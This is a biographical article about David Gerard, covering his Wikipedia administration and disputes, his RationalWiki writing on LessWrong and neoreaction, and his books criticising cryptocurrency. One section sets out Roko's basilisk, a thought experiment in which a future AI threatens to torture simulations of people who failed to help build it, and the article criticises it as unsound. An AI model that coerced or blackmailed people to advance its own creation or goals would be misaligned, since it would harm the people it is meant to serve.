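# David Gerard: Wikipedia editor, RationalWiki writer, cryptocurrency critic and co-writer of Pivot to AI

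## Early career and two decades on Wikipedia

David Gerard, born in 1967 in Perth, Western Australia, is a writer and former Unix system administrator who lives in London. He was an administrator of the English-language Wikipedia from 2004 to 2025. He has published two books against cryptocurrency, and since 2024 he has written Pivot to AI, a blog he began with the writer Amy Castor that attacks the AI industry. He also wrote much of the material about the rationalists on RationalWiki, a volunteer wiki that criticises and mocks pseudoscience and movements its writers reject. The rationalists are an online community that did much to spread the argument that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and some of Gerard's harshest critics are members of it or loosely connected to it.

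David Gerard was already a system administrator in the mid-1990s. In the April 2026 version of his author page, *About the author* (Gerard, 2017), he describes himself as retired from that work and says it included "keeping track of exciting new technologies and advising against the bad ones". An earlier version described him as still employed and as a volunteer spokesman for Wikipedia and RationalWiki, but the spokesman line has since been removed. He has won an award as a music journalist and has blogged about music at Rocknerd since 2001. His first cryptocurrency book, *Attack of the 50 Foot Blockchain*, came out in 2017, and *Libra Shrugged*, about Facebook's attempt to launch a currency, followed in 2020.

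In the 1990s, Gerard ran a website against the Church of Scientology and joined demonstrations, according to a profile by the pseudonymous writer TracingWoodgrains. He called the work "part of basic social hygiene" and wanted to deter other organisations from interfering with the internet. Julian Assange ran the server that hosted the site. The Church demanded that Assange reveal who had made the site, and he later cited the episode as part of his inspiration for founding WikiLeaks.

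That profile, published in 2024, is a detailed but hostile account of Gerard's years on Wikipedia. TracingWoodgrains claims to be a "close onlooker" with strong opinions, not a neutral reporter. Gerard declined to comment, saying he could not see it as a productive use of his time. The profile's quotations come largely from public archives and are more reliable than its interpretation of his motives.

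### How Wikipedia governs itself

Volunteers write and manage Wikipedia. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that operates the site, customarily stays out of disputes among editors. Anyone can edit most articles. Administrators, who are volunteers approved by other editors, can also delete and lock pages and block users. The policy on Wikipedia's administrators page forbids them from using these tools to gain an advantage in a dispute. The Signpost (2021), a newspaper that editors write about Wikipedia, counted 512 active administrators in early 2021.

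Most disputes about behaviour go to public noticeboards, where whoever turns up argues and then votes informally. JPxG (2025), in *News from ANI, AN, RSN, BLPN, ELN, FTN, and NPOVN*, likened the busiest of them to "a chaotic mixture of a school cafeteria and a school principal's office", with few written rules. One of its milder penalties is the topic ban, which bars an editor from editing anything about a named subject. In June 2025 an editor complained that someone was stripping sourced material from articles on an ethnic group. Within two days, nine editors had backed a topic ban on the complainant instead, and one had opposed it.

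The Arbitration Committee, an elected panel, ranks above the noticeboards and makes final rulings on conduct. It can impose topic bans too, and it can take away an administrator's tools. In rulings from the summer of 2009, recorded in *Arbitration Committee/Noticeboard/Archive 5* (2009), the committee barred one editor from articles about Barack Obama for six months and removed the administrator status of another, who had used a second account to fake support for his own positions.

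Two of Wikipedia's content rules matter for Gerard's career. The first, which took up far more of his time, is that a statement in an article needs a reliable source, meaning a publication that editors accept as support for it. The second is that an editor with a conflict of interest, whether an outside tie to a subject or a dispute with a person, should stay away from the article. Critics have raised the second rule over his edits about LessWrong, the rationalists' main early site, and the blogger Scott Alexander.

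### Administrator, address-checker and press contact

Gerard became an administrator in 2004 and had made more than 200,000 edits by 2024, according to TracingWoodgrains. He also served for a time on the Arbitration Committee. More unusually, he had access to CheckUser, a tool that shows the network (IP) address behind an account and so helps catch one person posing as several. Wikimedia's privacy policy makes these addresses confidential. When the committee gave the tool to five of its members in November 2005, The Signpost (2005) reported that Gerard had until then been one of only two widely available people with access on the English Wikipedia, along with Tim Starling, a software developer. Gerard had complained about the workload and said the site could use five more checkers.

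Many editors objected to the appointments, and some wanted a vote. Gerard replied in the comments under that article that CheckUser belonged with system administration, and that nobody holds elections for access to a confidential database or a server's master password. Some editors also asked for a public log of searches, but this was ruled out for privacy reasons, so the holders had to monitor one another. The arrangement relied heavily on the discretion of a few people, and Gerard's own discretion was questioned four years later.

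As Wikipedia's volunteer press contact in the United Kingdom, Gerard explained the site to journalists. He appears in BBC News pieces on whether quarrels among editors put off newcomers (August 2014) and on Wikipedia's twentieth anniversary (January 2021). The role gave him no editorial authority, but it made him one of the few editors known by name outside Wikipedia.

### The practical process essay and the removal of sources

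Gerard set out his view of rules in an essay on "practical process". TracingWoodgrains reports that Gerard wrote most of it and worked out much of the content with a fellow editor, Elizabeth Sandifer. Its central claim is that "instructions are useless to restrain the clueless or malicious", because the clueless will not understand them and the malicious will not care. Adding clauses to cover every edge case therefore mainly burdens people who already behave well. The essay recommends common sense instead and warns against arguing from the letter of a rule.

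One of its examples is the guideline on reliable sources. Editors write guidance as hard rules because they badly want others to follow it, and other editors then take it "as robotic instructions, regardless of damage to the articles". These editors strip articles of content and stop people from correcting press errors about themselves, and partisans use the guideline as a weapon. Gerard still held this view around 2011, when he told LessWrong readers that Wikipedia's trust in newspapers was absurd and would make anyone ever quoted in one laugh in horror.

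From about 2019 Gerard removed citations in bulk. TracingWoodgrains puts the total at more than fifty thousand edits, at dozens a day. In 2017 Wikipedia's editors had banned citations to the *Daily Mail*, a British tabloid, for poor fact-checking and fabrication. They have since argued over many other outlets and kept a colour-coded list of the results. Green means reliable, yellow unclear and red unreliable, while dark red marks a "deprecated" source, which editors may use only in exceptional cases. Once an outlet is red, editors can remove citations to it without arguing the point in each article.

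Wikipedia's editors treat the *Washington Free Beacon*, a conservative online newspaper, as generally unreliable. They based this on three short threads in which a dozen or so editors discussed it, most of them offering an opinion without evidence. Gerard then went through dozens of articles in a few minutes, removing whatever cited it.

His defence is that if a reliable source carries a fact, editors should cite that source, and if none does, "then the real world didn't care". He wrote that if *The Free Press*, a news and opinion site founded by the former *New York Times* editor Bari Weiss, reported the sky was blue, he would "see if I could find an actually-reliable source and cite that instead". His argument is stronger than his critics tend to allow. A reader cannot tell which claims from a careless outlet are true, and checking each one takes an editor far longer than adding it took.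 An important fact will usually have appeared in a better source.

Other editors have often objected, on talk pages and to administrators. According to TracingWoodgrains, Gerard kept removing citations during these discussions, and each one petered out without changing anything. In one case, another administrator pushed to ban a user who repeatedly criticised Gerard's judgment.

The stronger of the two main objections seems to be that Gerard edits without looking at the content. He removes signed opinions and film reviews along with factual claims, on the ground that a view published in a poor outlet deserves no weight. But a magazine's poor fact-checking does not affect whether a professor holds the opinion it printed, and the professor's standing might still be a reason to mention it.

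TracingWoodgrains also accuses Gerard of choosing sources by their politics. Gerard added the line "The truth is not in them" to RationalWiki's article on the *Huffington Post*, a left-leaning news site, but on Wikipedia he called the site perfectly normal as a news organisation. When another Wikipedia editor listed false stories run by *PinkNews*, which covers LGBT subjects, including one about a Scottish politician that it retracted only after she pursued legal options, Gerard answered that the claims of malpractice "didn't check out at all when we looked into them". He urged "extreme caution" about *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, and according to TracingWoodgrains he did so solely because of issues nearly fifty years old.

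These examples do suggest a lean, but they also show that Gerard often failed to get his way. Editors rate *Reason* as reliable despite his opposition, and they rate the *Huffington Post*'s political coverage as unclear, although he saw no reason to mark it down. They treat *The Free Press* and *Quillette*, a magazine he would like to see banned from the site, as unreliable, but as of 2024 he had not persuaded them to deprecate either. He has only one vote in the discussions, though he chooses which ratings he enforces and how fast.

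All this is hard to reconcile with the essay, which told editors to watch for damage to articles. Removing an accurate sentence damages an article, no matter who rated its source. Gerard could reply that little of value has been lost. Someone could test that by sampling his removals and counting how many took out true and useful statements, and how many of those statements were later restored with a better citation. TracingWoodgrains argues from chosen examples, and the total number of edits doesn't support either side.

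### The 2009 decision and the 2013 admonishment

In late 2009, after a post on Gerard's public blog, the Arbitration Committee voted to remove his CheckUser access and his Oversight access, which allowed him to hide material even from ordinary administrators. The Register's *Wikisupremes eject UK Wikispokesman from inner circle* (2009) reported accusations that he had published what appeared to be private data obtained through CheckUser and had been "repeatedly failing to maintain proper decorum in public fora". The Register, a technology news site, covered Wikipedia mainly as comedy, but it had seen internal emails.

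Mike Godwin, the Wikimedia Foundation's general counsel, sent the emails. He told the arbitrators that the case against Gerard fell short of due process and proper standards of evidence, and asked whether they could defend their statement if Gerard sued in an English court. He wrote that the decision looked "more like arbitrariness than arbitration". Godwin insisted that he was speaking for himself, but The Register pointed out that he had signed his first email with his job title and had expressed a "personal and professional preference". He then mediated a deal in which the committee hid its ruling from public view and Gerard publicly resigned both permissions.

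Editors were angry, mostly about the concealment. *Discussion Report And Miscellaneous Articulations* (Hiding, Dank and Pretzels, 2009) recorded the events in that week's Signpost. An arbitrator announced that Gerard had wanted the suppression because he felt defamed, and that policy allowed it. John Vandenberg, the arbitrator who had posted the original statement, apologised for his handling of it and resigned from the committee. Gerard said the committee appeared to be really objecting to a tweet of his quoted in the blog post, which he left online. His closing statement began "I love everyone" and suggested that people go and write something.

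It has not been proven that Gerard misused CheckUser. One editor thought the blog post reproduced an email along with its sender's IP address. If so, the address could have come from the email instead of the tool, but neither account from the time settles this. TracingWoodgrains writes that he "apparently" used his powers, and quotes leaked committee emails in which an arbitrator called him "a liability for the project(s)" after several requests to moderate his language. The emails are evidence that the committee had lost patience with him before the blog post, but not evidence of where the data came from. Gerard resigned both permissions and stayed on as an administrator, with no ruling left standing against him.

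The 2013 case concerned Gerard's use of ordinary administrator tools. In August 2013, Chelsea Manning, the American soldier who had given classified documents to WikiLeaks, announced her gender transition. An editor renamed her Wikipedia article over objections, and editors then moved it back and forth between the old and new titles. Gerard locked the page so that only administrators could change it, and opponents took the matter to the Arbitration Committee. According to TracingWoodgrains, the committee formally admonished him and barred him from using administrator tools on pages related to transgender issues. As described, this was narrower than a topic ban, because he could still edit those pages like any other editor.

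The objection to what Gerard did is that an administrator who locks a page on the version he favours decides the dispute for his own side, at least for a while, which the policy on administrators forbids. As TracingWoodgrains reads him, Gerard believed he had used his judgment and put a person ahead of procedure, much as the practical process essay recommends. The committee also banned Sandifer, Gerard's collaborator on the essay, who had published articles attacking Wikipedia's conduct in the affair. At the end of 2013 Gerard stood for election to the committee himself, complaining of its "strange and disturbing decisions" and of the harm they had done to Wikipedia's reputation.

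### Recall petition and resignation, July 2025

For most of Gerard's time as an administrator, ordinary editors had no direct way to remove administrators. The Signpost calculated in 2021 that, apart from inactivity and rare interventions by the Foundation, over 70 per cent of active administrators could lose the role only through the Arbitration Committee or by choice. The rest had promised to step down under conditions they wrote themselves.

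Editors later created a recall process that applies to every administrator. According to Wikipedia's administrator recall page as of August 2025, any editor with an established account can open a petition against an administrator who has not won a vote in the past twelve months. If 25 such editors sign within 30 days, the administrator must face a new vote within another 30 days or lose administrator rights. An administrator who receives at least 60 per cent support keeps those rights. If support is between 50 and 60 per cent, a small group of senior volunteers called bureaucrats judges the consensus. If one of the site's periodic administrator elections is due, the administrator can stand in that instead and needs 55 per cent support.

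Few editors were standing for administrator by the traditional open vote at that point. *Is no WikiNews good WikiNews?* (Kolbe, HaeB and colleagues, 2025) counted five candidates by that route in the first half of 2025, of whom three succeeded, a record low for the first half of any year. Gerard had been an administrator since 2004, so he would have been seeking approval from a largely different electorate than in 2004.

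An editor opened a recall petition against Gerard, and in July 2025 he resigned as an administrator. No source found for this report gives the petitioners' stated grounds or any reply from him, so the cause is unknown. The resignation also does not show how much support the petition had, because a petition closes early if the administrator steps down, regardless of how many people have signed.

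## RationalWiki, LessWrong and the dispute over his editing

While editing Wikipedia, Gerard also wrote for RationalWiki, which does not require its writers to be neutral. The rationalists' main complaint is that he let his RationalWiki work influence his Wikipedia editing.

### RationalWiki and Gerard's roles there

RationalWiki grew out of a dispute on Conservapedia, a conservative American alternative to Wikipedia. In April 2007 Peter Lipson, a doctor of internal medicine, tried to correct Conservapedia's breast cancer article, which linked the disease to abortion. Administrators questioned his credentials and blocked him, and in May he and several other contributors launched their own site. They meant it to cover pseudoscience, conspiracy theories, authoritarianism and fundamentalism.

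RationalWiki looks much like Wikipedia and volunteers write it in the same way, but the two sites have nearly opposite rules on tone. Wikipedia's neutrality rule requires editors to cover every significant view found in reliable sources, in proportion and as far as possible without bias. RationalWiki's writers start from a secular, progressive position and argue for it, often by ridicule. Its articles may well be accurate, but they are a poor place to find the best case for opposing views.

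*Reliable Sources*, by TracingWoodgrains, quotes a sharper complaint from a LessWrong user called Vladimir_M. He thought RationalWiki's writers assumed that mainstream academic opinion, or respectable left-of-centre opinion on political subjects, was right and that only cranks or extremists could disagree. He granted that this works for physics, but objected that it fails wherever academics are biased, because the writers never study the question for themselves.

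Gerard joined RationalWiki about a year after its launch and had made more than 30,000 edits by 2024. He was the site's system administrator and volunteer spokesman, and he owned its Twitter account. He also sat on the board of the RationalMedia Foundation, the charity that owns the site. The wiki's users elect the foundation's trustees under rules set out in its *Voter Information and Election Guide*. The foundation's minutes, *April 13, 2014* (2014), list him as one of five directors. He had left the board by August 2022, when the Rational Media Foundation (2022) published its list of trustees after that year's election. The exact dates of his term are unclear.

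According to the 2014 minutes, two plaintiffs were trying to sue the small charity in federal courts in Florida and Virginia, though neither had yet served it with papers. Gerard asked what would happen the next time somebody sued. Trent Toulouse, the operations manager, replied that some plaintiffs were more worrying than others and that editors should act early on legitimate complaints.

In a more serious case, several subjects of RationalWiki articles sued the foundation for defamation in April 2025. Some feared that the foundation would have to dissolve. It settled out of court within the month and agreed to delete the articles about the plaintiffs. The settlement doesn't show whether those articles were accurate, since a small charity may be unable to afford even a trial it would win. RationalWiki survived, and in March 2026 it had more than 8,000 articles and 314 active users.

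### From friendly critic to opponent

Eliezer Yudkowsky started LessWrong in 2009 around a long series of his own essays on how people deceive themselves, Bayes' theorem (a rule for revising a probability given new evidence) and the danger that a carelessly designed AI could destroy humanity. Gerard soon wrote a RationalWiki article about the site. He called most of the site's essays "very interesting" and Yudkowsky smart, but listed "the personality cult of Eliezer Yudkowsky" under "the bad".

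Gerard began posting on LessWrong in October 2010 and wrote more than 3,000 comments over the next few years. "LessWrong irritating me seems good for me," he wrote in his introduction. He read every post in the main section, found the site less strange than he had expected, and was pleased that its users rewarded criticism when he phrased it well. He described LessWrong to RationalWiki's readers as a "teetotalling and disapproving older brother". He assured LessWrong's users that RationalWiki was fond of them, and seemed disappointed when they didn't take its teasing as friendly. Yudkowsky gave him detailed criticism of RationalWiki's article on cold fusion and told him that "the right to mock has to be earned, not stolen".

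From early on, Gerard disliked LessWrong's jargon and thought its slogan that "politics is the mindkiller" protected a libertarian outlook from challenge. He stopped going to meetups after someone at one of them discussed race and IQ. In the summer of 2013 he complained about "the racists, sexists and Libertarians" on the site and the assumption that these were acceptable things to be. By early 2014 he found much of the site "utterly offputting and repellent", and that year he stopped taking part regularly.

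TracingWoodgrains connects this change to the Manning case and to the growth of a far right in parts of the internet that Gerard thought of as his own. The dates fit, but even some readers sympathetic to the rationalists complained that the profile's claims about his psychology went beyond its evidence. The reasons Gerard gave at the time seem sufficient to explain the change. He thought a discussion site's willingness to listen politely to any opinion had led it to give racists a hearing.

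In April 2014 he created RationalWiki's article on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out which uses of money and time do the most good and shares many members with the rationalists. He described it as "well-off libertarians congratulating each other", people who took harmful jobs, gave away some of their pay and never questioned the system that made charity necessary. Whether charity distracts from political change is a serious question, which other critics of the movement have raised more politely. When a few effective altruists tried to add their side to the article, Gerard reverted one of them and another user reverted a second, which was normal for RationalWiki.

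He later made a similar argument on Wikipedia, where it was harder to defend. He argued on a noticeboard for fringe theories that effective altruism belonged there because it kept recommending that people give all their money "to avert Roko's basilisk". This was wrong, because effective altruists fund work on AI safety out of concern that a badly designed AI might kill everyone. The basilisk is a threat against people who fail to help build an AI, and paying to make AI safer is not a way to avert it.

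### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko posted the argument now known as Roko's basilisk, after the mythical creature that kills with a look. It supposes a future AI that is far more capable than people and wants to do as much good as it can. The AI could prevent enormous suffering, and people would die in each year of delay whom it could have saved, so it would want people in the past to have hurried to build it. It cannot change the past, but people in the past can reason about how it will behave. If they expect it to punish anyone who knew it was possible and did nothing to help, they have a reason to help now, and so the AI has a reason to be the sort of agent that carries out the punishment.

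Many of the people concerned would be dead by then, so the AI would build simulations of them and torture those. This frightens only someone who thinks that a good enough copy of a person is that person, or matters as much, which was a respectable opinion on LessWrong. The argument gets its name from its last step, that only people who have read it are in danger. A threat cannot influence someone who has never heard of it, so the AI would have no reason to punish them.

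The punishment is the argument's weak point. Once the AI exists, torturing simulations cannot make it arrive any sooner, so an agent that considered only the consequences of its acts would not do it. The argument works only if the AI sticks to a policy because people could have predicted that policy, and if people in 2010 could predict such a mind in detail. It also fails for anyone who firmly ignores blackmail, because threatening that person gains nothing.

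Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it for five years. He treated it as a possible information hazard, an idea that can harm people who learn of it, and worried that it would distress readers. He could have had both concerns without thinking the argument was sound. The ban made the basilisk famous.

Gerard called the affair "a defining moment in the history of LessWrong" and predicted that every later history of the site would include it. There is a decent case for this view. Roko built the argument from ideas that regular users took seriously, so a newcomer could fairly ask where else those ideas led, and the founder of a site devoted to open reasoning responded by removing the post. But it was one post by one user, most people on the site moved on, and later accounts treated the stories of panicked readers as exaggerated.

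Gerard helped make the prediction come true. He worked on RationalWiki's basilisk article from early 2013 and returned to it hundreds of times. In July 2014 David Auerbach wrote about the basilisk in the online magazine *Slate*. The next day another administrator added a section on it to Wikipedia's LessWrong article, and Gerard began editing that article a day later.

### Neoreaction and Wikipedia's LessWrong article

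Gerard's second theme was neoreaction, an anti-democratic online movement that the programmer Curtis Yarvin started in 2007 with a blog he wrote under the name "Mencius Moldbug". Yarvin wanted a return to hierarchy and rule by one man. He had occasionally commented on Overcoming Bias, the blog from which LessWrong split off, and some of his followers later appeared on LessWrong.

The most concrete link is Michael Anissimov, who worked for years at Yudkowsky's AI institute and later became a prominent neoreactionary. Gerard cited him often. Anissimov told TracingWoodgrains that he began reading Yarvin around 2008 or 2009, hid his opinions from colleagues, and argued for them openly only after the institute let him go in 2012. Yudkowsky then denounced the movement, and Scott Alexander, a popular LessWrong writer, published a long rebuttal of Anissimov's claims. Anissimov's account could be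 self-serving, but the denunciation and rebuttal are public.

From 2014, Gerard became the most frequent editor of Wikipedia's LessWrong article. In 2015 he cut a block of favourable text, saying that an article "should not read like publicity material", and he later tried to add a list of related links containing only RationalWiki. In 2018 he deleted news of LessWrong's redesign because it lacked a reliable source. TracingWoodgrains objects that nearly all of these changes pushed in the same direction, though a Wikipedia editor could defend most of them individually.

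The neoreaction passage has a different problem, the origin of its sources. In 2016 Elizabeth Sandifer, Gerard's friend and his collaborator on the practical process essay, was raising money for *Neoreaction a Basilisk*, a book of essays. Gerard wrote that he had spent six months "researching, editing, copyediting and helping with the publicity". Sandifer thanked him for pointing out sources and cited his RationalWiki article on the basilisk. Adam Riggio, an acquaintance of Sandifer's, then wrote an essay about the book, and Gerard added that essay to the Wikipedia article to support the link with neoreaction. A reader following the footnote would have assumed that Riggio was an independent source. The acknowledgments and the edit history document each step.

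Gerard also cited a piece on the right-wing site Breitbart and one in the German newspaper *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, both of which tied neoreaction's origins to LessWrong. TracingWoodgrains guesses that the claim in both pieces came from Gerard's articles. The newspaper replied that two editors and a proofreader had read the text before publication but that the notes no longer existed, so the guess is unconfirmed. In 2019 a Wikipedia editor called PDVk deleted the section, arguing that all its sources went back to RationalWiki or to earlier versions of the Wikipedia article. Gerard called the editor a fringe theorist and asked for proof, and the section stayed.

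"All" was too strong, because a writer for the technology site TechCrunch had remarked that neoreactionaries occasionally "crop-up on tech hangouts like Hacker News and Less Wrong", which TracingWoodgrains accepts as accurate. But that remark is one clause about visitors, and it also names Hacker News. Gerard went much further when he told other editors that neoreaction was one of two things the wider world knew LessWrong for.

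The critics' best evidence is a survey in which fewer than 2 per cent of LessWrong's users identified as neoreactionaries. Gerard himself added the figure to the article in 2016, after someone objected that the movement was not popular on the site. He later questioned its reliability several times and removed it, while giving neoreaction its own section. In LessWrong's 2016 survey, 28 of 3,060 respondents, or 0.92 per cent, identified as neoreactionaries.

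People choose whether to answer such surveys, and some may have avoided an unpopular label, but neither effect is likely to have reduced a large faction to 1 per cent. The survey shows that neoreactionaries were rare on LessWrong, but not how much LessWrong mattered to neoreaction. The movement was so small that a few dozen people might have been a noticeable part of it. Finding out would have required asking neoreactionaries where they first came across the ideas. Gerard's moral complaint, that the site gave these people a polite hearing at all, does not depend on how many of them there were.

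A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum replied to TracingWoodgrains that the profile understates the link. The reader said contact was no longer confined to the internet, citing Manifest, a forecasting conference popular with rationalists, and an afterparty Yarvin hosted around it. This is a fair point about 2024, and it suggests that some rationalists were willing to socialise with Yarvin long after Yudkowsky and Alexander had rejected his politics. But attending his party is weak evidence of agreeing with him, and an event in 2024 cannot justify what Gerard put in an encyclopedia in 2016.

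The evidence available to Gerard at the time justified a sentence on neoreaction in the article, but not a separate section. When an editor asked in 2019 whether the section was needed, Gerard asked in return what was in the reliable sources. That is the correct question on Wikipedia, but he had helped with the book behind one of those sources. The article has since regained a survey figure, next to a statement that Yudkowsky rejects neoreaction.

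### The New York Times and the Scott Alexander topic ban

Scott Alexander is the pen name of a psychiatrist whose blog, Slate Star Codex, drew much of LessWrong's readership after 2013. Gerard had once recommended his posts, but by 2014 they had fallen out. Gerard thought Alexander was too charitable to neoreactionaries and too hard on the social justice left, while Alexander accused Gerard of repeatedly smearing him.

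In June 2020 Alexander announced that Cade Metz, a reporter for *The New York Times*, intended to print his real name in an article about the blog. Alexander asked Metz not to, citing his patients, death threats and calls to his workplace, and took the blog down. Gerard started work on Alexander's Wikipedia page the next day and quickly became its most active editor. He removed much of the material unrelated to the dispute with the newspaper and resisted adding articles that criticised the newspaper's decision.

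He also added an obscure academic paper that Alexander had published under his real name, and restored it each time other editors removed it. Under Wikipedia's policy, it is preferable to leave out the names of people who want them concealed. Citing a published paper is ordinary practice, and Gerard could have said that anyone determined to find the name could do so. But by his own account he was also encouraging Metz to print the name, which makes it hard to believe that he was simply interested in the paper.

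The article appeared in February 2021, after Alexander had left his job and published his name himself. Gerard wrote that he had sent Metz "SO MUCH material" and could see "the ghosts of what i sent" in the result, though the newspaper had put it through a "mealymouthed centrist filter". Elsewhere he called it "good enough". It is not improper for a critic to help a reporter. Metz knew whom he was dealing with, because he had covered Gerard's troubles on Wikipedia years before, and the newspaper decided what to print. Gerard's boasts also don't establish how much of the article came from him. In 2024 he similarly provided background for a critical article in *The Guardian* about a conference that TracingWoodgrains had attended, and this most directly prompted the profile.

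Wikipedia's editors objected to Gerard both supplying material for a newspaper article about Alexander and then going back to Alexander's biography to deal with responses to the article. When someone listed criticism of the newspaper from *The Hill*, *Reason*, the psychologist Steven Pinker and others, Gerard replied that none of it came from reliable sources. Editors rated *Reason* as reliable by 2024 at the latest.

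Under the conflict-of-interest policy, an editor who is in a significant dispute with someone, "whether on- or off-wiki", or is that person's "avowed rival", should not edit that person's biography or other material about them. Gerard answered that his accusers were "casting aspersions" and should produce edits on Wikipedia that proved a conflict. But the policy also covers disputes elsewhere, so a conflict could be shown without such edits. One of his supporters, Loki, argued that a dispute must have two sides. That is a reasonable reading of "dispute", though less so of "avowed rival", and in any case Alexander had been answering Gerard since 2014.

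Gerard had made a better argument earlier, when discussing effective altruism. He said that being an advocate for fringe movements "is not symmetrical with not being an advocate". Wikipedia depends on this distinction. A doctor who thinks homeopathy is nonsense has no conflict of interest in editing the article on it, and if every critic had to stay away, believers would write the articles on their own beliefs. Gerard's low opinion of the rationalists therefore did not disqualify him from writing about them, but his personal quarrel with Alexander did. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, once told another editor in a similar position that "the mere fact that you have a conflict with him" was reason enough to step away.

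In 2021 somebody proposed a topic ban on Gerard. Early replies favoured him. One supporter pointed out that sanctions are supposed to prevent harm, not to punish, and others thought a warning would be enough. Then Wugapodes, an administrator who had taken no part in the dispute, wrote an angry summary of it, saying that Gerard had called Alexander a neo-Nazi, had contributed heavily to a hostile article and had a conflict of interest "obvious to anyone with eyes". The editors imposed the topic ban. Since Gerard still denied having a conflict, a warning would have relied on him to keep away from pages he believed he was entitled to edit.

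The ban stopped Gerard from editing the subject at all, so it went further than the order over the Manning article, which was still on Wikipedia's list of editing restrictions in May 2024. The vote concerned Alexander, but TracingWoodgrains indicates that it also ended Gerard's work on the LessWrong article. Editors made no separate finding about that article, although the case there was at least as strong. In August 2014, Yudkowsky publicly accused Gerard of a pattern of malicious lying and asked people not to take Gerard's word for anything. Gerard argued with him, then kept editing the article about Yudkowsky's site for years.

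## The case against cryptocurrency in two books

Outside Wikipedia, Gerard is best known as a critic of cryptocurrency. He published his first articles mocking Bitcoin in 2011, when one coin cost about $6. Bitcoin is digital cash that people can send each other without a bank. Many computers keep a shared record of its transactions, called a blockchain, an idea that Ethereum and other cryptocurrencies later adopted. In 2015 and 2016 Gerard wrote on Rocknerd, his music blog, about schemes to rescue the music business with blockchains. He expanded one of those posts into a chapter of his 2017 book, *Attack of the 50 Foot Blockchain*.

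### The argument of the first book

Rocknerd's *Fools gold rush* (2016) describes a blockchain as "just a checksummed ledger of transactions with no central authority". A checksum is a short number calculated from data, and it changes if anyone alters the data. Each block of transactions includes the checksum of the block before it, so a forger who changed one block would have to redo every later one. Because nobody is in charge of Bitcoin, computers compete to add the next block by searching for a suitable number by trial and error, and the winner receives new coins. This "mining" is deliberately expensive, so that a forger would have to outspend all the honest miners.

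Gerard's first complaint is about Bitcoin's electricity use, which he put in 2016 at about the power output of Ireland. When the price of Bitcoin rises, miners can afford to use more electricity, yet the system handles no more payments than before. Bitcoin's defenders answer that the money spent on electricity pays for a ledger no bank or government controls. Gerard thinks almost nobody needs one, so his energy argument depends heavily on his argument about usefulness. The energy argument no longer applies to Ethereum, which gave up mining in September 2022 and cut its electricity use by more than 99 per cent.

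His second complaint is theft and fraud. Most owners leave their coins with an exchange, a company that trades and stores them, and nobody can reverse a thief's transfer. Exchange hacks are a regular subject for Gerard, and a June 2018 post on his site joked about the "extremely rare occurrences of crypto exchanges getting hacked once a week". In *Cryptos and bitcoins and blockchains, oh no!*, an article for Wikipedia's editors, Gerard (2020) blamed some disasters on well-meaning people out of their depth, such as those behind the failed exchange Mt. Gox. Others, such as OneCoin, were Ponzi schemes, which pay early investors with later investors' money. He argued that financial regulation exists because small investors lose their savings without it, and that cryptocurrency copied finance but left out the protections. The exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022 after its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried,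 misused customers' deposits, which is the kind of failure the book describes.

Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that move money automatically when set conditions are met. Gerard says they are neither smart nor contracts. A program cannot work out what the parties meant, and moving money does not make it a legal agreement. His main example is The DAO, an investment fund that ran on Ethereum in 2016. According to the book's blurb on AbeBooks, the fund attracted $150 million on the promise of "the steadfast iron will of unstoppable code", and a hacker then stole $50 million.

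The DAO's program sent an investor's money before it reduced that investor's balance, so the attacker used another program to withdraw repeatedly before the balance changed. The fund's terms made the code the agreement, so one could argue that the attacker had kept to it. Most Ethereum users then accepted an altered version of the ledger that returned the money. Programmers have since learned to avoid this bug, but the episode still supports Gerard's case because investors wanted people to overrule the code as soon as it did something they hadn't intended.

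The last claim, made to businesses, was that a blockchain would improve their record-keeping. Gerard answers that a company, or a group of companies, can nearly always agree on somebody to run an ordinary database, and then has no use for mining or for thousands of copies. In January 2020 he wrote that there were still no working systems "where the blockchain bit actually does anything". In *DeFi in full mania, Australian Senate fintech report*, Gerard (2020) cited a study published by the British Blockchain Association, which is not hostile to the technology. Almost half of the blockchain firms in the study gave no explicit evidence of a problem to be solved, and under 2 per cent had critically appraised evidence of results.

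Two large projects have failed since. In November 2022 the shipping company Maersk and IBM announced they would shut down TradeLens, their blockchain for tracking freight. That month the Australian Securities Exchange also stopped building a blockchain system to settle share trades and wrote off about A$250 million. JPMorgan moves clients' money on its own blockchain, so "no working systems" would be too strong today. But the bank controls that ledger, and Gerard would presumably ask why it didn't use a database.

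### "Tiny Human", total sales $133.20

The British musician Imogen Heap released the song "Tiny Human" on 2 October 2015. Ujo Music, a start-up, offered it for 60 cents through a smart contract on Ethereum. IBTimes UK's *Imogen Heap shows how smart music contracts work using Ethereum* presented the release as a demonstration that artists could sell music without intermediaries.

Sales on a public blockchain are visible to anyone, but Gerard first told readers that the figures were unavailable. He corrected himself after a Reddit user showed him where to look. Rocknerd's *Imogen Heap doesn’t make the blockchain hype make sense either* (2015) gives a total of $95.81, and an update from August 2016 gives $121.54. The final count in the book, also given in *Excerpt from chapter 12 of Attack of the 50 Foot Blockchain*, is 222 sales at 60 cents each, or $133.20. Gerard later wrote that the release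 had received hundreds of articles, so it may have had about as many articles as buyers.

His explanation was that iTunes and Netflix succeeded against free file-sharing by being easier to use, while buying "Tiny Human" was harder than either. A buyer first had to obtain ether, Ethereum's currency. Most of the problems he lists came from the primitive state of Ethereum's software at the time, so a later attempt might go better.

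The figure is also a little unfair to Heap, since few people pay for a song they can get free. PRS for Music's *Imogen Heap releases song via blockchain* reported that she had released the song and its separate recorded parts free, for people to "use, enjoy and experiment with", and hoped to start a conversation. Gerard's complaint holds up better against the press, which kept citing the release as a sign of the industry's future without asking how many copies it had sold. Ujo itself later described its staff as technologists with "a special hammer, looking for the right nail".

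### Libra and the central banks

In June 2019, Facebook announced Libra, a planned single digital currency for use around the world, including inside Facebook's messaging apps. An association of companies based in Switzerland would manage it and hold a reserve of national currencies and government debt to keep its value fairly steady, making it a stablecoin. Facebook said Libra would make sending money cheap and help people who had no bank account.

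Gerard's second book, *Libra Shrugged: How Facebook Tried to Take Over the Money*, came out in November 2020. The past tense in the subtitle was deliberate, although Facebook had not yet given up. The book's case is mainly political. It argues that Facebook had borrowed its ideas about money from Bitcoin enthusiasts and had not understood how governments would react to a private currency with potentially billions of users. It also argues that states use their control of money to manage their economies and pursue criminals, and had no reason to give Facebook any of that control.

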